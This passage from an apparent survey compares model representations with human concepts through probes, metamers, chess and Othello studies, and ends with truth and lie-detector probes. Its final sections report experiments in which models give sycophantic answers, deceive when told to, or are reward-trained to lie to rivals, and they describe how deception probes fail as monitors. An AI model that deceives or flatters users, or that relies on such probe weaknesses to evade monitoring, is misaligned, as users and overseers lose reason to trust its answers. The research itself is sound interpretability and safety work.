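Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They score a grouping by the number of bits a category gives about which item is meant, plus a weighted measure of the spread within categories. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. But the spread is measured in the model's representation, and k-means, which produced the clusters, works by reducing that spread. The clusters' advantage is therefore partly built in, and is weak evidence that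 people and models organise meaning by different principles.

The poor match on typicality may cause problems with borderline cases when teaching concepts. People readily agree that a dress is clothing but are less sure about a plaster. If a model doesn't place the plaster further from the centre of the category than the dress, a few labelled examples of typical clothing give little guidance on where the category ends.

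### As tasks become more abstract

Sorting objects into kinds is one of the easier things people do with concepts. Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, gave three increasingly difficult tasks to more than 200 networks, macaques, US adults and children, and Tsimane people, an Indigenous group in the Bolivian Amazon. In each task, the participant sees a sample and picks the option that matches it. The match depends on visual and semantic similarity in one task, on how regular a shape is in another, and on relations between things in the most abstract task.

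As the tasks became more abstract, the choices of both the networks and the macaques moved further from those of human adults. Li and colleagues suggest that networks that fail to behave like people may resemble earlier stages of development or evolution. Yet when they compared internal representations, they found structure that the networks shared with every human group. Architecture, scale, training method and training with language all affected the match, whereas architecture and scale hardly mattered in the 2022 results on similarity between objects. Their conference abstract gives no numbers, so it is hard to tell how large these effects were.

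Other work suggests that the gap isn't fixed. According to *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, networks of various architectures, sizes and training methods can match human behaviour on shapes well. The layer that matched best was always the last one in convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns all over a picture, but it was in the middle in transformers trained on pictures with text. People who attach a linear head to the last layer by habit may therefore miss an abstract concept that an earlier layer represents better.

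The relational task, on which the networks seem to match adults worst, is also the closest of the three to "the doctors agree".

### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

All these comparisons use ordinary pictures and words. Another approach is to look for unusual inputs on which people and networks disagree completely. *MAME* defines metamers as inputs that differ physically but that a system processes as equivalent. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light to people.

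To make a metamer for a network, researchers record its activations at one layer for a natural picture or sound, then adjust a different input until it produces nearly the same activations there. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that people often could not recognise these metamers. For example, a metamer of a dog photograph may look like meaningless texture to a person.

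Every recognition system has to treat some different inputs alike, or it could not recognise the same dog in two photographs. VGG-16 turns more than 150,000 pixel values into 4,096 numbers, so many different pictures must produce the same numbers. However, networks and people differ in which variations they ignore.

Metamers can show that a layer fails to capture a human concept, which similarity scores can't. If two inputs have the same representation at a layer, every head attached to that layer gives them the same label, whatever its weights. Suppose one input is a photograph of a dog and the other looks like noise. Then no head on that layer can exactly match the concept "a person would see a dog here". A learner that requests labels only when its candidate rules disagree would never request one for the noise once it had the photograph's label.

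Such inputs almost never occur by accident, so the approximation error on ordinary photographs may still be close to zero. These inputs matter when something, such as the planner in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, searches for ones that a classifier will accept.

### Whose concept?

So far, "the human concept" has mostly meant an average over many people. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied how much individuals differ. They collected judgements of similarity and of features for words in two domains, grouped people whose answers were alike, and estimated the total number of groups with a statistical method that ecologists use. Even common nouns had at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning. People were mostly unaware of this and wrongly assumed that others shared their meanings.

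If ten variants of a concept were equally common, two people chosen at random would have the same one 10% of the time. Some variants are probably more common than others, which would raise that figure. Two variants may also apply to nearly all the same cases people meet, so people with different variants may still give most things the same labels.

Averaging hides much of this variation. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs on a screen by similarity, then do the same with captions of those photographs. The group's average arrangements of photographs and captions correlated at 0.781. Comparing individuals' arrangements in pairs, one of photographs and one of captions, gave an average correlation of only 0.161. Some of that drop is noise, which averaging removes,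 and some is probably real difference between people. People agreed with one another less about captions than about photographs, which matters if people intend to specify a concept in words.

Simkova and colleagues also tested the networks that Doerig and colleagues had trained to predict captions from photographs. These networks matched people's arrangements better than otherwise identical networks trained to name object categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2025 method trains networks towards answers pooled across people, and they list differences between individuals and cultures among its limits.

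Disagreement also causes a technical problem for learners that ask people for labels. If one labeller counts a squash as a fruit and another doesn't, no single rule fits both sets of labels, even if each person's concept is in the learner's hypothesis set. A learner that discards every rule that contradicts a label will then eventually have none left. Its trainers could rely on a single labeller, take a majority vote or write down a definition, but written definitions can have faults too. When four medical experts used the method of Boggust and colleagues to check a collection of hospital records, they found that the labels didn't always follow the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. They also found known problems in the classification itself, some of which the organisation has since corrected.

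## Linear probes for human-labelled concepts

Similarity scores compare whole representations, and a model's answers to odd-one-out questions depend on all its layers. A linear probe tests more directly whether a concept can be learned from a model's representations, because it is the same kind of classifier as the linear head people would train to teach the concept. Researchers label examples of the concept, fit the probe to some of them, and count its mistakes on the rest.

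### Probing for ambition

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, probed language models for four abstract concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Their procedure has the usual steps, with more care than usual over the first two:

1. Choose a concept and write a definition that sets out which features a passage must have to count.
2. Produce examples that differ only in the concept. GPT-4o wrote two new passages on the pattern of a passage from an old book, one with the concept and one without. In one pair, a man announces that he aims to reach a million followers, and a woman posts that she needs her followers to see something.
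3. Label the examples. A second GPT-4o prompt labelled every passage. The researchers revised the prompt until it agreed with student labellers on more than 90% of at least 360 passages, then kept only pairs whose two labels differed. This left between 8,296 and 15,350 passages per concept.
4. Extract activations. Feed each passage to the model under study and record the representation of its last token at every layer, or the average over all its tokens.
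5. Fit a linear probe at each layer, using 70% of the passages for training and 10% for tuning.
6. Test the probe on the remaining 20%.
7. Compare the score with baselines.

In Llama-3-8B, the probe for ambition was 92% accurate at the last layer, measured against GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o agrees with people on 90% of passages, the probe could agree with people on anywhere from 82% to 98% of them, depending on how many of GPT-4o's mistakes it repeats.

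Different sets of examples for the same concept can also lead to inconsistent conclusions, according to earlier work described by Schut and colleagues, whose chess experiment appears below.

### From a probe's errors to the hypothesis set

A probe is one linear rule, so the best linear rule on the same representation is at least as good. The probe's held-out errors therefore put a limit on the approximation error of a linear head. If a probe makes errors on a fraction e of m held-out examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

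approximation error ≤ e + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

If a probe is wrong on 3% of 2,000 held-out examples, its approximation error is at most 5.7% with 95% confidence. No similarity score gives such a guarantee. This bound requires that nobody used the held-out examples to choose the probe, for instance by picking the layer that did best on them.

A network may still represent a concept when a linear probe for it has a high error rate. The probe may have had too few labels, the penalty on its weights may have been too strong, or the concept may be readable at another layer.

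The bound also covers only cases drawn in the same way as the test set. In the example of the two doctors, a probe trained and tested on scans where at most one doctor reports a tumour makes no mistakes on those scans, but it gives the wrong answer for every scan where both do.

### A probe can fit anything

Training accuracy is no use as evidence. Suppose a layer computes 4,096 numbers and people have labelled 2,000 examples. A linear rule has 4,096 weights and a threshold, which makes 4,097 unknowns. Write each label as +1 or −1 and require the rule's score for every example to equal its label:

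w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ, for i = 1 to 2,000

These are 2,000 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. If no equation's left-hand side is a linear combination of the others, the equations have a solution for every choice of labels. Each of the 2²⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the examples then has a linear rule that fits it perfectly.

Testing on held-out examples reveals this kind of overfitting, because a rule fitted to coin flips does no better than chance on new ones. It doesn't reveal whether a probe has memorized labels for individual words. Suppose we probe for parts of speech, and the word "dog" appears 50 times in the training sentences and ten times in the test sentences. A probe that can identify "dog" from its representation can memorize that it is a noun. It will then do well on new sentences even if the network doesn't represent nouns as a category.

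Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as category 17 and "run" as category 3. The probe can solve it only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Then:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

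They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags. They compared linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer, which are small neural networks that can compute more complicated rules. In the table, "untrained" means that ELMo's word lists were trained but the layers above them, which combine words in context, had random weights.

| Representation | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
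|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 points on the meaningless one. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units barely lowered its score on the real task. Dropout, then the most common way to limit a probe's power, didn't reliably help.

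*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still recommends control tasks, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) identified a weakness in them. Control tasks give words random labels, so a representation that makes words easy to identify makes the task easier, whichever probe is used. The 2022 paper's prompt-based probe scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the control task, so by selectivity it looked like the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

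Whether a probe's accuracy comes from the probe or the network hardly matters for what a linear head can learn. If the head gets 97% of held-out cases right, its hypothesis set contains a rule that accurate. Selectivity does matter for predicting how the head will perform on unfamiliar cases, because a head that relies on memorised words has no basis for classifying a new word.

### Baselines from text and from untrained networks

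Labels can be easy to predict from the surface of a text, as the last row of the table shows. ELMo's training on words in context added less than one point to part-of-speech accuracy. Training helped more when Hewitt and Liang probed for a relation between words, namely which word in a sentence another word depends on grammatically. The first trained layer scored 89.7% on this task, compared with 79.9% for the untrained layers.

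As a surface baseline, Abdelwahab and colleagues also averaged the fixed lists of numbers that Llama-3-8B assigns to words before any processing, which discards word order. A probe on this average detected ambition with 87% accuracy, so the model's layers added about five points. The difference was greater on longer texts. They generated 50 stories of 32 sentences in which the concept appeared only in two sentences linking the paragraphs. The probe on the last token's representation rose above its threshold at those two sentences and fell below it afterwards, while the probe on the running average failed to track the concept.

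Some of their other controls are less informative. When they shuffled the training labels, accuracy on the original test set fell to about 50%, but any probe trained on shuffled labels should score about that, even one powerful enough to learn the concept without help from the model. Shrinking the probe is a better check. A probe using 80 numbers per passage instead of 4,096 still detected ambition with 80% to 88% accuracy at the three layers they list.

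A probe's baseline should account for other features that could predict the labels. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore uses labels shuffled only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

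Subtracting a baseline can also introduce errors. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) probed for signs that a model had seen a set of test questions during training. A probe will use any difference between the suspect questions and the comparison set, including topic and style, so Braun compared it with probes for surface differences alone. The accuracy of those baseline probes varied by up to 29.1 percentage points across a model's layers. Estimating the correction also added random variation that the significance test had not fully allowed for, and including it raised the p-value of the one apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A five-point advantage over a text baseline, like the one for ambition, could be real or partly depend on how the researchers built the baseline.

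### Chess concepts without human games

The best-known probing results date from 2021 to 2023 and come from systems that are now old. They are still useful because the researchers could check the labels exactly and because the chess network was trained without human data.

Most of the networks discussed so far trained on photographs people took or text people wrote, which could explain why they acquired human categories. That explanation does not apply to AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 and which learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed it for concepts already written as code: the parts of the scoring formula in Stockfish 8, a strong chess program, and 116 others, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

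Each layer has 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. They compared these probes with probes on the raw board, probes trained to predict random numbers, and probes on the network at earlier stages of training. For numerical concepts, they measured the probes' accuracy by r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction.

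Many concepts became much easier to decode from the network's activations during training, often starting at about step 32,000 of a million. Probes predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75 by the tenth of 20 blocks of layers. They could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. A second training run gave similar results.

The failures matter as much for the hypothesis set:

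- The probes read some concepts poorly in every layer, including the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. A few scored near zero. Most of the poorly read concepts involved pawns.
- Stockfish's overall measure of threats also scored fairly low, although specific threats, such as the chance to capture a queen, were easy to read.
- For threats and for the difference in piece counts, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. A linear head on the last layer would therefore miss concepts that the network had computed earlier.

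McGrath and colleagues caution that the penalty on the probes' weights may have caused some of their failures. A queen can stand on any of 64 squares, and a probe limited to a few activations can miss information spread across the board. There is also no value of r² above which a concept is definitely present.

They also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was most wrong. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish searches further ahead in the middle of an exchange, so its formula doesn't need to account for the capture, but AlphaZero's network apparently does. The probe agreed with the human-written concept on typical positions but differed systematically on one unusual kind.

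### Whose disc is it?

A probe can detect a concept in a network without showing that the network uses it. The evidence on use is clearer for the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves, written as sequences of squares, without the board or the rules. The model learned to predict legal next moves almost without error.

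They then probed for whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified about 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7% on the trained model, compared with 26.2% on an untrained one. To test whether the model used this board information, they changed its activations until the probe's output matched a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped, and let the model continue. Its predictions mostly switched to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce.

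Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were almost perfect, and adding or subtracting the probe's direction changed the model's moves.

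The relation between the two labellings is the same as the one between the doctors' reports and their agreement. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move, and let t be 1 if that player is Black. The disc is black when m and t are both 1 or both 0:

| Disc belongs to the player to move (m) | Black to move (t) | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | black |
| 1 | 0 | white |
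| 0 | 1 | white |
| 0 | 0 | black |

No linear rule on m and t gives the colour. A linear head mostly failed to recover "black" from a real network that had learned the board and used it, even though it could recover the closely related concept "mine".

Suppose people had labelled only positions with Black to move. "Black" and "mine" would then apply to the same discs. A linear probe for "black" would look almost perfect on held-out positions of the same kind, but it would get nearly every disc wrong in positions with White to move.

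### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) gave the Llama 2 language models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks. They fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the representation of the last token of each name or headline. With the largest model, the probes reached an R² of about 0.91 for places around the world and about 0.36 for places within New York City. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better, so whatever information the representations contain about these quantities seems to be linearly readable.

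Place names contain clues of their own, since spelling often gives away a language and therefore a region. The right comparison is with a control that has the same names but no geography. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), an earlier set of geography probes, shuffled the true values among the places ten times and averaged the resulting errors:

error reduction = 1 − (probe's error / average error with shuffled values)

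A probe that is wrong by 1,000 kilometres where the shuffled version is wrong by 4,000 scores 0.75. Comparing against the shuffled version can expose a probe that guesses the middle of the map, but not one that relies on spelling. In a harder test, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole regions, such as a country, out of the probes' training data. The probes did considerably worse on these regions, though better than chance. They tended to get the relative direction of the missing region right but its exact position wrong. This suggests that the model has some sort of map, and that the probe partly memorises how to convert it into human coordinates.

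A readable coordinate makes only some geographical concepts available. A linear head that could read only latitude could separate north from south, but it could not pick out the tropics, because they are a band in the middle. A head for "tropical" would need another feature that the model happened to compute.

Probes have also found directions related to whether a statement is true, although that concept raises problems of its own.

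### When concepts appear during training

More recently, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied when concepts become readable during training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, they followed 12 concepts in two Pythia language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The concepts included parts of speech, grammatical relations, categories of noun and verb, and statistics such as word frequency. They measured each probe's selectivity at 19 points between step 1 and step 143,000, and found that it generally rose and then levelled off.

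They also measured whether training was acting on the concept at that point. For each next-word prediction, they computed the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the representation would most affect the prediction error. They then measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lay in the directions the probe uses. If a probe uses 15 of 1,000 dimensions, the same number of randomly chosen directions would hold 1.5% of the total on average. If the probe's directions hold 6%, the ratio is 4 and the score is log₂ 4, or 2. Wang and colleagues subtract the same score for a control-task probe and call the result Concept Energy.

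The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. The result depends on the definition of the peak. The counts fell to 8 and 7 with the highest peak instead of the first, and to 4 in each model with the point at which half the total had accumulated. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, so training can return to a concept long after a probe can read it.

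Wang and colleagues checked one concept against the smaller model's behaviour. The probe had to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb would be singular or plural. A baseline that used only the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time. The probe reached 93% after about 1,000 steps, cutting errors by more than half. Its selectivity rose fastest at about step 300, whereas the model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest at about step 1,400. This suggests that a linear head could have learned the concept well before the model's outputs reflected it. They caution that Concept Energy measures pressure from the training objective and is not evidence that the model uses a concept.

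### Why a richer probe does not settle matters

In Othello, the probe with a hidden layer found what the linear probe missed, but a more powerful probe isn't always more informative. As McGrath and colleagues point out, a photograph contains the same information after someone scrambles or encrypts its pixels reversibly, and a sufficiently flexible probe could decode it. Likewise, as long as a layer keeps the information in its input, such a probe can compute any concept that depends on the input, so we learn nothing about the network from its success.

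Interventions have the same problem if the map between activations and concepts is unrestricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then swap the value of a variable between two inputs, use the map to make the same change in the activations, and check whether the network's output changes in the same way as the algorithm's. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an arbitrarily complex map can match any network to any algorithm. They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". After the swaps, the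 models' outputs matched the algorithm's 100% of the time, although the models could not do the task.

The intervention on the Othello model is more convincing than this, because Nanda's version only needed to add a fixed direction to the model's activations. Restricting a probe to linear rules assumes that networks store concepts linearly, so the probe will miss some concepts. For people who plan to train a linear head, though, the restriction matches the learner they will use. As Braun notes, a failed linear probe shows only that the concept is not linearly readable at the point probed.

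### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Every result so far concerns a concept that someone had already named and labelled. McGrath and colleagues could probe for hundreds of chess concepts because programmers had turned them into code. Abdelwahab and colleagues chose their four concepts "somewhat arbitrarily" and caution that the results may not carry over to others. Concepts with names, clear criteria and ready-made labels are probably the most useful for prediction and the most common in training text, so they are likely to be easier to read than a typical intended concept. We therefore can't use the share of successful probes to estimate the chance that a new concept is readable.

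Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, searched in the other direction and looked for concepts in AlphaZero that chess players lack. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected.
2. Find a direction in the representation, with as few nonzero weights as possible, along which every step of the chosen line scores at least as high as the rejected ones.
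3. Keep the direction only if positions that exemplify it can teach an earlier version of AlphaZero to choose the same moves. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. Keep it only if the representations of AlphaZero's own games can reconstruct it better than those of human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

They then gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on the surviving concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. In total, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in about 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 afterwards. One improved from none out of 12 to five, and another from six out of 16 to seven. Nobody took the second test without the lesson, and the two sets of puzzles may have differed in difficulty, so part of the improvement could be due to luck, practice or easier puzzles. One grandmaster solved a puzzle before the lesson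 but missed one based on the same concept afterwards.

Even so, AlphaZero seems to represent some concepts that are unfamiliar to the best human players but that they can learn. Probes for existing chess concepts would not have found these concepts, since nobody could have labelled the examples.

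## Truth as a test case for probes

True statements differ from false ones in many ways besides truth. People say them more often, their words are more likely to appear together, and a helpful assistant usually gives them as answers. A probe could rely on any of these differences and still score well on held-out statements, so truth is a good test case for whether a probe has found the intended concept or a close substitute. A reliable truth probe would also be useful in practice, because it could reveal when a model's answer contradicts information in its own representations.

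### A direction that transfers between topics

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran simple statements built from fixed templates, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", through three sizes of the language model LLaMA-2. They trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones on one topic and tested them on others. In the models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

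Shared wording can't explain this. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which rechecked published probing results, a classifier that used only the words of the number comparisons scored 49% on the Spanish statements, while the probes scored 97%.

The truth probes also did not simply detect probable text. The 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", although "France" makes the statement false. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements on some datasets where false statements tend to be more probable than true ones.

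They also tested whether the models use the direction by adding it to the representations of false statements, subtracting it from those of true ones, and checking whether the models labelled the statements differently. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats altered false statements like true ones, or the reverse. With a direction taken from number comparisons, the effect in the 70-billion-parameter model was 0.66 for turning false into true and 1.03 for turning true into false. In the 13-billion-parameter model it was only 0.26 and 0.53, although the probes were about as accurate.

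Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that next-word prediction produces such a direction because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so distinguishing true text from false helps a model predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer model on such data, and it first memorised individual facts and only later separated true statements from false ones.

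Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their results can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because all of their templated statements are uncontroversial. Testing false statements that nearly everyone believes would separate truth from common belief, and a truth probe would be most useful on such statements.

### The word "not"

Other probes had already failed a much simpler test. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes with hidden layers on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, using statements about six subjects. The probes classified statements about a seventh subject, scientific facts, with 81% to 83% accuracy. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies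 to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that this pattern could come from a feature that represents how closely a statement's words are associated. "Paris" and "France" are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". A statement is true if its words are associated and it has no "not", or if they aren't associated and it has one. This has the same form as "the doctors agree", so if a layer represents only association and negation, no linear head on that layer can classify all four kinds of statement correctly.

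The results for different layers fit this explanation. They are given as AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a ranking that is exactly backwards. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements ranked such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was about 0. In the middle layers they ranked both kinds well.

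Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (*Truth is Universal*, 2024) attribute the failures partly to the training examples. They found one direction that separates true from false statements in general, and another along which true and false swap sides when the statements are negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two, and adding negated statements to the training data separates them. Their classifier was 94% accurate on simple true and false statements.

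Opposites cause probes the same trouble as negations. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that a probe trained on "larger than" statements was only 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and 55% accurate in the 70-billion-parameter one. The probe transferred much better to Spanish vocabulary, so success on a distant topic doesn't guarantee success on a close one.

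### Searching without labels

Human labels carry human mistakes, so some researchers tried to find truth without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No". It normalises the two groups of representations separately, to remove the difference made by the final word. A linear probe then assigns the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training reduces

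loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss doesn't favour truth. For any yes-or-no feature h of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the first term (h − h)² = 0. Since h is either 0 or 1, the smaller of h and 1 − h is also 0. Every such feature therefore gives a total loss of zero, the lowest possible. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute all these features, so the feature that training finds depends on the representation.

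In experiments, the method found whatever feature was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. The model's representations still grouped the reviews into positive and negative, but more weakly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned her opinion. When it described only her general attitude, almost half of the probes still learned that attitude in the cases where it applied.

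### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Probes trained with labels do better, but what they learn depends on the examples. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested them on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind also worked well on the others.

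They then tried two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user with impressive credentials had stated a preferred answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched from its original answer to the user's. For the other kind, they first told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so true statements counted as the lies.

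Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both sets, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on the pretence set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds. A score that far below 0.5 makes sense, because the false statements in the probe's training data were labelled "honest".

Yet a single linear probe trained on all the sets together did well on each, about as well as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that the representation contains directions of varying generality, from some that work across all the sets to others that work on only one. A probe may therefore fail to transfer because its training examples were too narrow, even if a general direction exists. They caution that a new kind of deception could still evade a broadly trained probe.

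A general direction may also be useful for detecting truth even if the model doesn't use it. In the smaller Llama-8B, shifting activations along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model favour correct answers to factual questions slightly more, on average, while shifting them along the general direction made it favour correct answers slightly less.

Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to change how it represents these concepts. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter model before chat training and 0.62 after it. A probe that works on one version of a model may therefore work less well on the next.

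### When the truth is also the expected answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to isolate the problem. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. Someone building a truth probe might train it on conversations with allies, where the model is honest, and then use it to monitor conversations with rivals.

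With an ally, however, the true bit t always equals the prescribed answer a. Labelling these conversations by truth or by prescribed answer gives the same labels, so we can't tell from the training data which of the two a probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

A simplified representation shows how the wrong one can win. Suppose that it contains two numbers, t and 3a, where the prescribed answer has the larger scale because the model is about to give it. A probe's score is u × t + v × 3a. Any weights with u + 3v = 1 score every ally conversation correctly, as 0 or 1. A penalty on large weights favours the pair with the smallest u² + v², which is u = 0.1 and v = 0.3. The score is then 0.1t + 0.9a. The intended rule, with u = 1 and v = 0, fits the same labels:

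| Speaker | True bit (t) | Prescribed answer (a) | Score 0.1t + 0.9a | Score t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, labelled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally, labelled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival, unlabelled | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rival, unlabelled | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both rules are right about every ally. The first rule is wrong about every rival, and its AUROC on rivals is 0.

Jayabahu's measurements come close to this extreme. A Gemma-2-9B model, rewarded for playing the game well, gave every rival a false answer. At its final layer, a truth probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, averaged over three training runs. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. A linear probe could therefore represent the intended concept, but training on allies alone did not select it. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might wrongly conclude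 that the model had hidden or discarded the truth.

Identical labels don't always lead probes to learn the wrong rule. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, two probes both scored perfectly on held-out ally conversations, but one scored 0.080 on rivals and the other 0.986.

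The probes trained on both kinds scored perfectly, but they had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. The bit also appears in the prompt, so a probe may be reading a copy of it. To test this, Jayabahu ran a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe scored at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But probes trained on the stated-bit game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on the worked-out bits, so the direction was less general than a perfect score suggests. It is also unclear whether the model used the direction, since pushing the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along it made at most two answers in 1,000 truthful.

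### Separating truth from obedience

Role-play is a more natural setting in which the expected answer differs from the truth. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026) instructed three language models to play 15 characters whose beliefs conflict with the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 responses and tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception.

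At first, most of the probes seemed to work. But every false answer came from a prompt that assigned a character, and every true answer from an ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also built a test in which the correct answer disobeys a formatting instruction. For example, the model must put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]". The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one:

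| What the probe trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts and their negations, in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
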